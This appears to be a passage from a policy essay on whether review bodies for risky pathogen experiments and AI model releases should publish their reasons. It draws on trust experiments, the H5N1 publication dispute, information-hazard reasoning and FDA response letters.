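The reasons for a decision matter more for rare disasters than for most government decisions, because outcomes provide so little feedback. Suppose a panel approves 50 experiments, believing that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic. If the panel is right, there is a 99.5% chance that none will. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, the chance is still 95.1%, so 50 safe experiments would be only weak evidence that the panel's estimate was right. School inspectors and bank regulators often learn of their mistakes when schools fail or banks collapse. People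 who judge pandemic risks have to rely on near misses, such as needle pricks and spills, and on the quality of the reasoning.

Publication achieves little if nobody competent reads the record. *The effect of transparency in trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) describes critics who think most of what governments disclose is too complex even for experts to digest. A risk assessment for an altered flu virus fits that description. But accountability does not require a large audience, because a few virologists or model evaluators can find a flaw and explain it to journalists and lawmakers.

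Someone must also be able to act on what they find. *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors* (Juhl and Hilpert, 2019) cites research showing that open institutions make politicians more responsive to the public. Politicians want to win elections, but pathogen reviewers and AI executives do not face voters, so pressure on them has to come from legislators, courts, funders, customers or their own staff. Publishing a bad rationale will not correct it if none of these groups acts on it.

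### Reasons and deliberations

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguished transparency in rationale, which means publishing the reasons for a decision, from transparency in process, which means revealing the discussion that led to it. For the flu approvals, transparency in rationale would have meant a statement of why the benefits justified the risks, with the facts behind that judgement. Transparency in process would have meant minutes or a recording of the panel's meeting, showing who raised which doubts and how the others responded.

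A dissent involves both reasons, such as the argument that a project is too dangerous, and process, such as who made that argument. An agency can publish the argument without the name.

Mansbridge's (2008) *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* helps explain when people can reasonably settle for reasons alone. Mansbridge argued that constituents need to do little monitoring of a representative who shares their goals and has a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty, because choosing the right person is then more efficient than watching them. This approach suits decisions that are unpredictable, hard to monitor and in need of flexible judgement, and it relies more on representatives explaining themselves than on punishing them.

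Expert review fits much of that description, but neither the HHS panel nor the AI companies met all the conditions. The panel's members were anonymous, so outsiders could not verify their reputations. AI executives are not anonymous, but they judge products their companies want to sell, so their goals only partly match the public's. On Mansbridge's account, a panel that deliberates in private has a stronger duty to reveal who is on it, and a company that reviews itself needs closer monitoring than a disinterested panel does.

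### Experiments on trust

De Fine Licht and Naurin (2010) observed in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* that governments often open up their procedures, assuming the public will then see their decisions as more legitimate. Political scientists have since tested that assumption by giving people different amounts of information about the same decision.

In one set of experiments, participants read short scenarios about representatives making decisions in a school, such as adopting new rules of conduct. Some read the reasons for the rules, and others read about the deliberations. In an early version of the paper, de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) reported that officials could make a closed-door decision significantly more legitimate by carefully explaining it afterwards. Full openness did better only when it showed people arguing respectfully and rationally. In the final version,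 *When does transparency generate legitimacy?* (2014), they called the idea of a simple positive link between transparency and legitimacy naive.

The 2013 study by Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues was less encouraging. It consisted of three experiments in each of two countries, with 381 Dutch and 279 South Korean students. Participants read web pages about how a government body had made a decision, what its policy was or what the policy had achieved, while a control group read none. They then rated the body's competence, benevolence and honesty on five-point scales. Koreans who read a complete account of the decision-making rated the government's competence 0.93 points lower than the control group did. A balanced account of the policy lowered the rating by 0.4 points, and news of poor results lowered it by 1.06. Dutch ratings barely changed, and openness did not make either government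 seem significantly more honest.

The researchers attributed the contrast partly to national culture, especially how far people accept inequalities of power. Their design cannot establish this, because the Dutch students read about local air pollution and the Koreans about national policy on identity theft. The students came from top universities, and some of the Korean groups were small. The result still gives good reason to doubt that openness reliably raises trust. The researchers concluded that officials "should expect no wonders from transparency".

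A later Dutch experiment used a case closer to an approval decision. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (2019), surveyed 1,546 adults chosen to match the Dutch population. Each read about one regulator, responsible for financial markets, schools or health care. A control group received only a general description. Everyone else read that the regulator had caught an organisation breaking the rules, given it a second chance and eventually penalised it. Some of them also read how the regulator had decided on the penalty, why, or both.

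Information about the decision raised trust in the education and health regulators but had no statistically significant effect on trust in the financial one. The overall effect was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in trust. Across the three regulators, announcing the decision without reasons raised trust about as much as explaining it. Giving reasons raised trust further only for the education regulator, whose decision participants found hardest. That is mildly encouraging for pathogen and AI reviews, which also involve hard decisions. But the researchers suspected that finance was too abstract and technical for the information to make people feel closer to the regulator, and the same could be true of virology or machine learning.

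Juhl and Hilpert tested how people react when they learn that a process was secret. They asked 2,575 people in a representative German panel to rate an imaginary agreement between the EU and Australia, on either trade or the environment. The agreement's likely effects were identical for everyone rating the same topic. The table gives the share of people who would rate each agreement favourably, as predicted by their statistical model.

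| What people read about the negotiations | Trade agreement | Environmental agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 76% |
| The public had full access at every step | 56% | 76% |
| The public had no access until the end | 36% | 57% |

Juhl and Hilpert estimated that secrecy lowered the chance of a favourable rating by almost 16 percentage points on average. Openness improved ratings only for the less popular agreement. People in the "secret" group rated the agreement lower even though they knew that the negotiators had published the results online afterwards.

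This is consistent with the school experiments, because the German participants read that the results were public but received no explanation of them. HHS did something similar with the flu projects when it publicised the funding and withheld the risk reviews. The German study measures how much trust an agency loses when people know it has kept a secret, while the 2013 study measures how people react to what an agency discloses. An agency that publishes its reasons could avoid the first loss and still lose trust because readers dislike the reasons.

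A general right to request records may not increase trust either. Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin reported two survey experiments in *Latent transparency and trust in government*, and found that awareness of freedom-of-information rights had no relationship with trust in US agencies, or a slightly negative one.

### Should anyone aim for more trust?

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her BBC Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust* (2002), that societies should want people to trust those who deserve it, and that a general rise in trust is no achievement if some of it goes to the incompetent or dishonest. She regarded deception as a greater threat to trust than secrecy, and doubted that openness would do much to stop it. Disclosure can give readers a lot of information they cannot assess, which leaves them more suspicious and no better at telling good institutions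 from bad ones. People may also write blandly or evasively if they know that others will read everything they write.

Her distinction between trust and trustworthiness strengthens the case for accountability, because the public ought to trust a panel less if its published rationale shows that it ignored a serious risk. The Korean students' lower ratings are therefore hard to interpret. The students may have misjudged a competent government or corrected an inflated opinion of it, and the experiment had no independent measure of competence to show which.

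The worry about unusable information is a good objection to releasing thousands of pages of raw files. It is a weaker objection to publishing a short rationale that names the main risks, the alternatives and the deciding considerations, because specialists can assess the rationale and journalists can ask them about it. Outside evaluators can also read more than the public does and report whether the conclusions hold up, as METR did at Anthropic, but the public then needs reason to trust the evaluators.

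O'Neill's prediction about bland and evasive writing is harder to answer, because it concerns what publication does to the record itself.

### What publicity does to reviewers

NIH's argument that secrecy lets reviewers speak frankly has some experimental support. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, modelled a committee whose members care about their reputations and hold private information of varying accuracy. They compared three levels of transparency and tested the main predictions in a laboratory. Transparency made members worse at pooling what they knew, both when they talked and when they voted. On a pathogen panel, a virologist with a half-formed worry about an experiment might similarly keep quiet for fear of looking foolish in public.

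Evidence from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee is mixed. Juhl and Hilpert cite a 2008 study by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, which found that members voiced less dissent in meetings after a change that made the discussions more public. They also cite a later paper in which Stephen Hansen and colleagues found pressure to conform, but also signs that publicity pushed members to contribute more. Hansen and colleagues judged that the second effect was probably stronger.

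The laboratory and Federal Reserve studies concern openness about deliberations. A panel that meets privately and then issues a joint statement of its reasons does not expose any member's tentative remarks, so these findings are weak evidence against publishing a rationale. Warren, Mansbridge and colleagues see a similar trade-off in political negotiation, where closed-door meetings can help people find compromises but may also breach democratic principles. Brookings (2016) defended open government against its critics, accepting that officials need some secrecy but arguing that they already had more than enough.

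Publishing reasons can still distort them. A reviewer who expects hostile readers may give the reasons that are easiest to defend instead of the real ones. For instance, if an AI company released a model mainly because a rival was about to release a similar one, its public rationale might dwell on safeguards. Publicity could also make reviewers too cautious, because people will reread their rationale if they approve an experiment that causes an outbreak, but nobody will know if they reject one that would have led to a vaccine. Some people would welcome that bias where a mistake could kill millions, but it would also block some beneficial research.

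Agencies can limit the first problem by publishing the document that decision-makers used, with redactions marked, instead of a separate account written for the public. Anthropic's sentence about a factor of two is an example of what can get lost between versions.

Naming reviewers could also expose them to harassment, which can hurt them whether or not it changes their decisions. The chair of the HHS panel cited threats against NIH staff. Few scientists have the expertise to judge these experiments, so a panel could struggle to replace members who left out of fear.

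However, agencies do run panels whose members are publicly named. In 2020 Inglesby contrasted the anonymous HHS panel with NIH's study sections, which judge ordinary grant applications and have public membership lists. University biosafety committees now have to name their members in the minutes they post. The UK's food safety regulator goes further and streams committee meetings live, according to the 2019 Dutch study. These examples show that agencies can recruit people who accept publicity. They are weaker evidence that members speak as candidly in public, because nobody can observe what the same people would have said in private, and most of their work is much less likely to attract threats than a decision to alter a pandemic virus.

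Publishing a list of members, without a record of who said what, would let outsiders check expertise and conflicts of interest with a moderate loss of candour. It would still expose members to harassment, so an agency might withhold a name when it has evidence of a threat. The ITPRB's duty to provide its members' names would do little to help outsiders make these checks if the names went only to officials. Naming decision-makers is less of a problem at AI companies, because the executives who approve releases are public figures whose jobs include answering for such decisions.

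### Applying this to rare catastrophes

None of these experiments involved a decision with a small chance of killing enormous numbers of people. The closest evidence comes from decisions about health care. In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, de Fine Licht (2014) argued that openness is less effective when officials must trade off human life or well-being. Her doctoral thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, drew on five scenario experiments and found that openness could reduce legitimacy when decisions involved life and death. It also found that giving people mainly the justification for a decision could work as well as or better than fuller openness.

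The rationale for a flu experiment has to include such a trade-off explicitly, weighing the chance that an accident will kill people against the chance that the knowledge will save others. Many readers may find that calculation offensive, even if the panel did it well. Others may dismiss a 1 in 10,000 risk as negligible, although a 1 in 10,000 chance of millions of deaths amounts to hundreds of expected deaths. The health care findings do not show which reaction would be more common, because patients denied a treatment face a likely and immediate loss, whereas a laboratory pandemic is improbable and would affect strangers around the world.

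So an agency that publishes its reasons for approving such work should not promise that this will increase public trust. The German results suggest that the agency would suffer if people discovered that it had acted in secret, as they did in 2019, but that is as much a reason to avoid getting caught as a reason to be open. The stronger reason to publish is that outsiders might find a mistake before the experiment begins, and with so little feedback from outcomes, there may be no other chance to find it. This supports publishing the rationale, the main evidence and the substance of any dissent. It gives much less support to publishing transcripts or individual votes, which could make reviewers less willing to raise the doubts that matter most.

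Researchers could test some of this on real reviewers by comparing biosafety minutes from before and after NIH's posting rule took effect in June 2025, to see whether committees now record fewer votes against projects, give vaguer reasons or lose more members. The comparison would be imperfect because NIH changed its advice on what minutes should contain at about the same time, but it would be much closer to the work of a pathogen panel than studies of students reading about school rules.

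## Could a published decision help someone cause harm?

Anyone can read a published rationale, including people who want to copy a dangerous experiment or steal a dangerous model. How much it helps them depends on what kind of information it contains and what they could already find elsewhere.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts these risks partly by the form the information takes. Specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, can be hazardous, and so can a general idea, because a skilled person may be able to work out the details. Drawing attention to something already public can add risk, because a person looking for ways to do harm otherwise has a huge number of options to search through. Bostrom also described "enemy hazards", in which information makes an adversary more dangerous, as when a burglar learns when a family will be away.

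### Four ways a decision could help

A decision record can draw attention to a dangerous idea. When an expert panel refuses an experiment as too risky, it singles that experiment out from thousands of others. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples in which a signal with no technical detail had this effect. Japan took Western countries' public renunciation of biological weapons as a sign that such weapons were useful, and went on to develop and use them in the Second World War. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

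A record can also confirm that something works. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating a nuclear bomb made it more likely that others would succeed in building one. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* warns that showing a weakness in practice may create more hazard than describing it in theory. In this respect, a decision made before an experiment is safer to publish than a research paper, because there are no results to confirm yet. AI records usually lack that advantage, because by the time a company decides on a release, it has tested the model and knows what it can do.

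A record may reveal weak points, such as a laboratory's unfinished security upgrade or a gap in the monitoring of a model. It may also supply a harmless-looking fragment that becomes useful when combined with others. Lewis and colleagues compare such fragments to pieces of a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing, and the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous.

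The risk also depends on who reads the decision. Lewis and colleagues argue that a sophisticated state probably already knows anything obvious or could easily rediscover it, while a less capable group might never have thought of it. A decision record would therefore most help a group that has the skill to act on an idea but not to come up with it.

### The H5N1 papers

The most thorough public argument about these hazards concerned the ferret experiments by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He then submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted one to *Nature*. The US government asked the NSABB whether the journals should publish the papers.

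The board first advised publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Its members were unanimous and called this recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences, according to the official statements reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought the main finding, that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, would alert the world to prepare, but they feared that the methods could help someone build a virus capable of causing a pandemic.

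This plan needed a way to give the missing details to flu researchers and health agencies, and the journals' editors would consider redacted versions only if there was one. No such system existed. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that US policy since 1985 had offered only open publication or classification, and that classifying work done in an unclassified setting was impractical.

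In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They decided that redaction was not viable because nobody could quickly build a system that sent the details to health agencies around the world and kept them confidential. Several participants also pointed out that the methods were not new, so knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details.

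The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers. This time it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The NSABB (2012) attributed the reversal to additional information that had changed its "risk/benefit calculation". Fouchier's team had clarified that its virus spread through the air between ferrets but killed them only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. New field data suggested that knowing the mutations could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains. The majority also feared that other countries would think the United States was hiding useful information and stop sharing their own.

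The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse in the near term. They doubted that health agencies would benefit soon, because natural viruses might evolve differently and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread. One of them, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had designed the meeting's agenda to produce the result, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible, denied this and said Osterholm had misunderstood some facts and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance. On 20 April the government accepted the majority's advice, and both journals published the papers later that year.

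The reversal does not show that the first advice was wrong, because the papers had changed and officials had told the board that they still had no way to share details selectively. Advisers and editors have tended to favour publication in the end. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists disputes over the 1918 flu virus, two bird flu viruses and horsepox, all of which were resolved that way. The hazards may have been modest each time, but reviewers who first see a paper when it is ready to print have few good options left. This is one reason Lewis and colleagues want reviewers to consider information hazards before the work begins.

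### The board's own decision record

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), which explains the board's vote, is an unusually full decision record. It gives the vote on each paper, the majority's and minority's reasons, an assessment of the laboratories' safety and the conditions attached to Fouchier's paper. It does not list the mutations or describe how to produce them. NIH had put it online by 14 April, before either journal published its paper.

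A decision record can leave out the materials, quantities and steps that scientists need from a methods section to repeat an experiment, because its readers need to judge whether reviewers weighed the right things. They could dispute the majority's claim that the altered viruses were not both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, or the minority's pessimism about surveillance, without instructions for making the virus.

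The record carried some risk because it disclosed that six members considered one paper more dangerous than the other, and why. That risk was small when both papers were about to be published in full, but it would have been greater if the journals had published redacted versions, because readers could have used the record to tell which missing details were most worth working out.

The comparison with approvals also has a limit. By 2012 the kind of experiment Fouchier and Kawaoka had done was public knowledge, whereas a decision about a proposed experiment could reveal an unpublished idea. That concern was weak for the 2018 flu approvals, since similar methods had been in print for six years. HHS could have published reasons as detailed as the board's without revealing the basic idea.

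Inglesby and Lipsitch, who criticized those approvals, made a similar distinction. They wanted the government to publish its risk assessments, but they also wanted a presumption against sharing the altered viruses, or the materials for making them, with other laboratories. They worried that published sequence data would let scientists anywhere recreate a virus in laboratories with unknown safety standards.

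### Rating the parts of a record

After the dispute, NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) identified four warning signs that bird flu research should not be published in the usual way: the work produces a strain that could do substantial harm, the harm could come soon, vaccines and other defences are inadequate, and misuse would take little further information or skill. The board left open whether a study had to show all four.

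The last sign is the most useful for judging a decision record. A person who has read why a panel approved an experiment still needs the method, the virus and the skill to use them. Nobody has measured these hazards, so the ratings below are judgements of how much each part of a record would add to what a capable wrongdoer could already find.

| Part of the record | Pathogen project | AI model |
|---|---|---|
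| Existence of the review | Low; medium if the title gives away a new idea | Low; medium if the model is unannounced |
| Criteria | Low | Low in general terms; medium if exact enough to help a developer aim just below the line |
| Outcome | Low for an approval; medium for a refusal that describes the experiment | Low for a release; medium for a model held back as dangerous |
| Conditions | Low for the type of containment; high for security arrangements | Low for the type of safeguard; high for its workings and known gaps |
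| Rationale | Low to medium, depending on how precisely it describes misuse | Low to medium, depending on how precisely it describes weaknesses |
| Evidence | Low for summary risk estimates; high for methods, sequences and misuse scenarios | Low for overall scores; high for test questions and working attacks |
| Reviewers' names | Low for misuse, though reviewers may face threats | Low, though thieves might target staff with access to the model |
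| Dissents | Medium, because a dissenter is likely to explain what could go wrong | Medium, for the same reason |
| Decisions not to review | Low, but a long list might show which designs escape scrutiny | Low, but a list might show which models have weaker protection |

Most parts of a decision file have a low risk rating when published in summary and a higher one when published in detail. The most dangerous item in a pathogen file may be the applicants' account of how others could misuse the work. A panel can publish its conclusion about that account without publishing the account.

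Refusals are a harder case than approvals. In 2020, Carrie Wolinetz argued that NIH might be unwise to advertise an idea too alarming to fund, which is a sound application of Bostrom's attention hazard. Her argument justifies withholding a description of the experiment, but not which of the eight criteria the proposal failed, since a reason such as "the laboratory could not show adequate containment" would not help a wrongdoer.

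### Three hazards particular to AI

Publishing the questions used to test a model can spoil the test. Developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet, so a later model may have seen the questions and answers and could score well from memory. Reviewers would then have weaker evidence about what it can do. Tests on viruses do not have this problem, because publishing a test on one virus does not change how the next one behaves. Test questions about weapons could also serve as a study guide. Publishing only overall scores and a description of the abilities tested carries little of either risk.

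Publishing capability thresholds is a smaller concern. When a company says it will add safeguards once a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, it names a danger that many people already discuss. A precise threshold creates an incentive to land just under it, but a developer that sets its own threshold already knows where it is, so secrecy would only stop outsiders from noticing a suspicious score. Secrecy makes more sense when a government sets the threshold and the developer is being tested, as with the NSA's classified benchmark.

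Announcing that a dangerous model exists and that its developer is withholding it combines several hazards. In April 2026 Anthropic sent a preview of its Mythos model to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). The South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported that Anthropic had limited access because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. In June, months after warning about the original, Anthropic released a public version with cybersecurity tasks blocked, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

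Rival developers and hostile governments learned from the announcement that a model like Mythos was possible, and thieves learned who had one. The announcement also alerted software companies outside the 150 organisations that already knew about the model that they should repair their products quickly. No one has measured how much it helped attackers or defenders. It probably helped attackers little, because other developers were pursuing similar abilities and a secret shared by 150 organisations is unlikely to last. Publishing the unrepaired flaws that Mythos had found would have been much more dangerous.

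### A rule, with invented numbers

*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* proposes that officials, publishers and funders agree on criteria for redacting or delaying methods when the foreseeable harm outweighs the benefit of immediate disclosure. A simple version of that test is to publish an item if

B > (p₁ − p₀) × H

where B is the benefit of publishing, p₁ is the chance of misuse if the agency publishes, p₀ is the chance if it does not, and H is the harm that misuse would cause. The subtraction is there because Lewis and colleagues measure a hazard by how much it adds to what is already widely available.

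The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a flu experiment could accidentally start a pandemic that kills 1 million people, and that deliberate misuse of the same technique would kill as many. The chance of misuse is 3 in 10,000 even if the agency publishes nothing. If the agency publishes its rationale, outsiders have a 2% chance of exposing a mistake in the review, and fixing that mistake would lower the probability of an accidental pandemic by 0.001. The expected benefit of publishing is 0.02 × 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 20 lives.

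| Item | Expected lives saved | Chance of misuse if published | Added chance | Expected lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | 20 | 3.01 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 |
| Full laboratory protocol, on top of the rationale | 10 | 4.01 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

The agency should publish the rationale and withhold the protocol. Publishing the protocol too would raise the chance of catching a mistake by another percentage point, which would be expected to save 10 lives, but the added risk of misuse would be expected to kill 100 people. Blaming publication for the whole 4.01 in 10,000 chance of misuse, including the baseline risk that exists without it, would overstate the protocol's hazard about fourfold. If the protocol were already in a journal, publishing it again might add almost no risk of misuse, and the agency should then publish it.

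In this example, the added chance of misuse would have to be 20 times higher, at 1 in 50,000, before publishing the rationale did as much harm as good.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule is unreliable when the possible harm is vast but very unlikely. In the example, an accident and an attack would be equally deadly, so the number of deaths cancels out and only the probabilities matter. Suppose instead that an attack could kill 1 billion people. With the same 1 in 1 million added chance, publishing the rationale would cause 1,000 expected deaths and prevent 20. If the added chance were 1 in 100 million, it would cause only 10 and still prevent 20. Reviewers can't reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so they can't use the rule to decide whether to publish.

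The board's 2012 draft report makes an exception for such cases, in which benefits are not weighed against risks. It says researchers should not communicate a study, whatever its benefits, if it would let people with little skill cause severe harm to large populations soon, using readily available materials, and no adequate defence exists. These conditions have to be narrow, because a ban on publishing anything that might conceivably contribute to a catastrophe would cover most of microbiology. A typical rationale falls far short of meeting them, though a detailed protocol might meet them.

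Lewis and colleagues add that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it is worse than overestimating it. The same reasoning applies to the experiment itself. If reviewers are unsure how likely an accident is, outside scrutiny of their estimate is more useful.

The rule considers one item at a time, so it can miss the added risk when items are combined. Suppose a list of viruses held at a laboratory and a note on its security upgrades would each add a 1 in 1 million chance of misuse if published alone. Those risks add up to 1 in 500,000. But someone with both documents might know what to steal and when, which could raise the chance to 1 in 10,000, or 50 times that sum. Different bodies may publish the pieces, as when a university posts its biosafety minutes and a federal agency posts its conditions. Whoever publishes the second piece has to count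 the first as part of the baseline and consider what others are likely to publish next.

Publication is also irreversible. An agency can release a withheld document later, but it cannot recall one that people have copied. Waiting can therefore be worthwhile even when the expected benefit of publishing now is slightly higher, especially if a vaccine or a software fix is on the way. The board suggested delaying some results until countermeasures were available. However, Lewis and colleagues point out that information can become more hazardous as the techniques for using it get cheaper, so a detail that seems harmless today may not be in ten years.

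Delay also suits methods and test results better than the reasons behind an approval, which outsiders need before the experiment starts.

### What secrecy hides from defenders

Withholding information can also increase the danger, as a discovery about botulinum toxin showed. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of the toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to let them publish without the genetic sequence, and it agreed. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research* that they knew of no earlier life-science publication redacted for security reasons.

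The decision limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment, although it looked responsible. When other laboratories received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked and that the toxin was less novel than the first team had thought. Secrecy had helped a mistake about the toxin's danger go uncorrected. Lewis and colleagues conclude that excessive caution can get in the way of assessing a risk.

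The Australian government made a similar point when it favoured publishing the 2001 mousepox experiment, arguing that another laboratory might make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising what it could create. Some experts also credited the paper with encouraging work on smallpox drugs, because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough. But Lewis and colleagues argue that a paper must meet a higher standard if its worst case is the release of a vaccine-resistant smallpox.

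Secrecy deprives other reviewers of information, as it does other laboratories. If the scientists whose proposal the HHS panel rejected in 2024 took the idea to a private foundation or a foreign government, reviewers there might never learn of the rejection, because the public list does not identify the proposal. If an AI developer does not disclose why it halted a training run, competitors have to discover the same problem themselves. Secret work may also alarm other governments. Inglesby and Lipsitch warned that if the United States moved pathogen experiments into classified programmes, other countries might worry about what it was doing.

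Trying to keep something secret can draw attention to it. Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices someone trying to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. The public argument over redacting the H5N1 papers made the experiments famous well before the papers were published.

Defenders and other reviewers do not always need full publication, and a private channel may serve them better if one exists. But much of what they need is not hazardous. In 2022 The Intercept published the correspondence about the 2013 accidents in Kawaoka's laboratory and left out one document to protect the laboratory's security.

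## When does commercial confidentiality justify withholding a decision?

Withholding a record for commercial reasons protects someone's lead over competitors rather than public safety. HHS called its flu reviews proprietary in 2019, and Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on research speed because it might help rival developers. Both may have had real secrets to protect, but that justifies withholding only the parts of a file that contain them.

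### What the law protects

A trade secret is information, such as a process for growing a vaccine, that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable care to hide. The law punishes people who steal trade secrets, but owners may publish their own. An AI developer can therefore disclose anything about its own decisions except what it has promised partners or customers to keep private.

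Public agencies have less freedom to disclose because they hold other people's secrets. The US Freedom of Information Act lets them withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to claim by no longer requiring companies to show that release would cause them substantial competitive harm. They need only show that they normally keep the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for officials to disclose such information without legal authority. Officials therefore risk more by publishing too much than by publishing too little, which usually leads only to a complaint.

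The exemption does not automatically cover what an agency itself did. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2010), a federal appeals court ordered the central bank to release records of its emergency loans. The court reasoned that a loan's existence was not information that the Federal Reserve had obtained from the borrower. By the same logic, an agency's own information includes its approval of an experiment, the date and conditions of that approval, and its judgement that the risk was acceptable. Passages that repeat the applicant's unpublished data may still qualify for protection.

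Nobody can use the Act to get records directly from a private company. The Act covers an AI developer's decision record only if a federal agency holds a copy, and the exemption would then protect much of what the developer supplied.

### What a rival could learn

The table lists the commercially sensitive details that a full decision record might contain. The last column is a judgement about how long each would be worth hiding.

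| Detail | What a rival could do with it | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier AI model** | | |
| Computing power used in training | Estimate the cost of matching the model | Until a newer generation replaces it |
| Training data | Collect or license the same material | Possibly years |
| Training methods | Copy them without paying for the failed attempts | Until others discover them |
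| Launch date | Bring forward its own release | Until launch |
| Unreleased abilities | Learn that a goal is within reach and move staff on to it | Until release, or until rivals catch up |
| **Grant proposal** | | |
| Unpublished idea | Do the experiment first and take the credit | Until the scientist publishes |
| Early results | Build on them | Until the scientist publishes |
| Possible invention | Develop a competing version | Until the scientist applies for a patent |

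Most of these details have little to do with why a reviewer judged a risk acceptable. A launch date is irrelevant to whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Training methods are harder to leave out, because a developer that cites them as evidence of a model's safety has to describe them. METR's study of Anthropic was difficult to publish for a similar reason, since figures on how fast AI is speeding up research are evidence of danger but could also help competitors.

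Virologists have less reason than researchers in most fields to worry that someone else will publish first and get the credit, because few laboratories have the containment facilities to compete with them.

### The letters that drug companies summarised

Drug regulation is the best available test of what happens when a reviewer keeps its reasons confidential. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a drug in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter that lists the drug's deficiencies and often suggests how to fix them. For decades the agency kept these letters secret unless it later approved the drug, so companies could largely choose how to describe them. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Evolving Complete Response Letter Disclosure Practices* (2025) explains that FDA regulations also barred the agency from revealing that an unapproved application existed,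 unless someone had already disclosed it.

FDA staff could compare the agency's letters with companies' press releases because they had the letters. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (BMJ, 2015), Lurie and colleagues examined 61 letters sent between August 2008 and June 2013. They split each letter into separate statements about problems with the drug and looked for matching statements in the company's press release. Gaffney (2015) reported the study's results in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*.

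| What the letters contained | Total | Matched in press releases |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about whether the drug worked | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new trial of safety or effectiveness | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 |

No company published the letter itself, according to Doshi (2015), in *The many problems of the research enterprise*.

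The 14% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they were. It counts every statement equally, so a press release that gave the main reason for a refusal but left out ten minor points would score badly. The researchers also worked for the agency whose letters they wanted published. These limitations don't justify leaving out the deaths. Seven letters are too few for a reliable rate, but a higher death rate is hardly a trade secret, and patients and doctors would want to know about it.

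Applicants disclosed even less at an earlier stage, when the FDA declines to review an application because it is incomplete. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (2021), a later FDA study, found that they had disclosed only 16 of 103 such letters and 35 (5%) of the 644 reasons in them.

These companies could mislead people without lying, by repeating only some of the agency's reasons. The agency knew the rest but said nothing. When the reviewer is silent, the public hears only the applicant's account. In BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, the investment analyst Ritu Baral recalled a company that kept insisting it needed more clarity about what the FDA wanted. Baral eventually obtained the FDA's letter and the minutes of the company's meetings with the agency, and found that the FDA had been clear and consistent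 throughout.

### Publishing the refusals

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed that the agency publish these letters. The eye-care company Bausch+Lomb warned that this could expose confidential trial designs, while the drug maker GSK supported the idea as long as the agency protected details that would truly hurt a company's competitive position. The FDA did not act on the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, who later ran the agency, wrote after he left that industry's objections had never been the obstacle. The problem was the number of staff needed to redact the letters, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*.

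In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters about drugs it had since approved. Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* that most of the letters were already public. The larger change came that September, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly.

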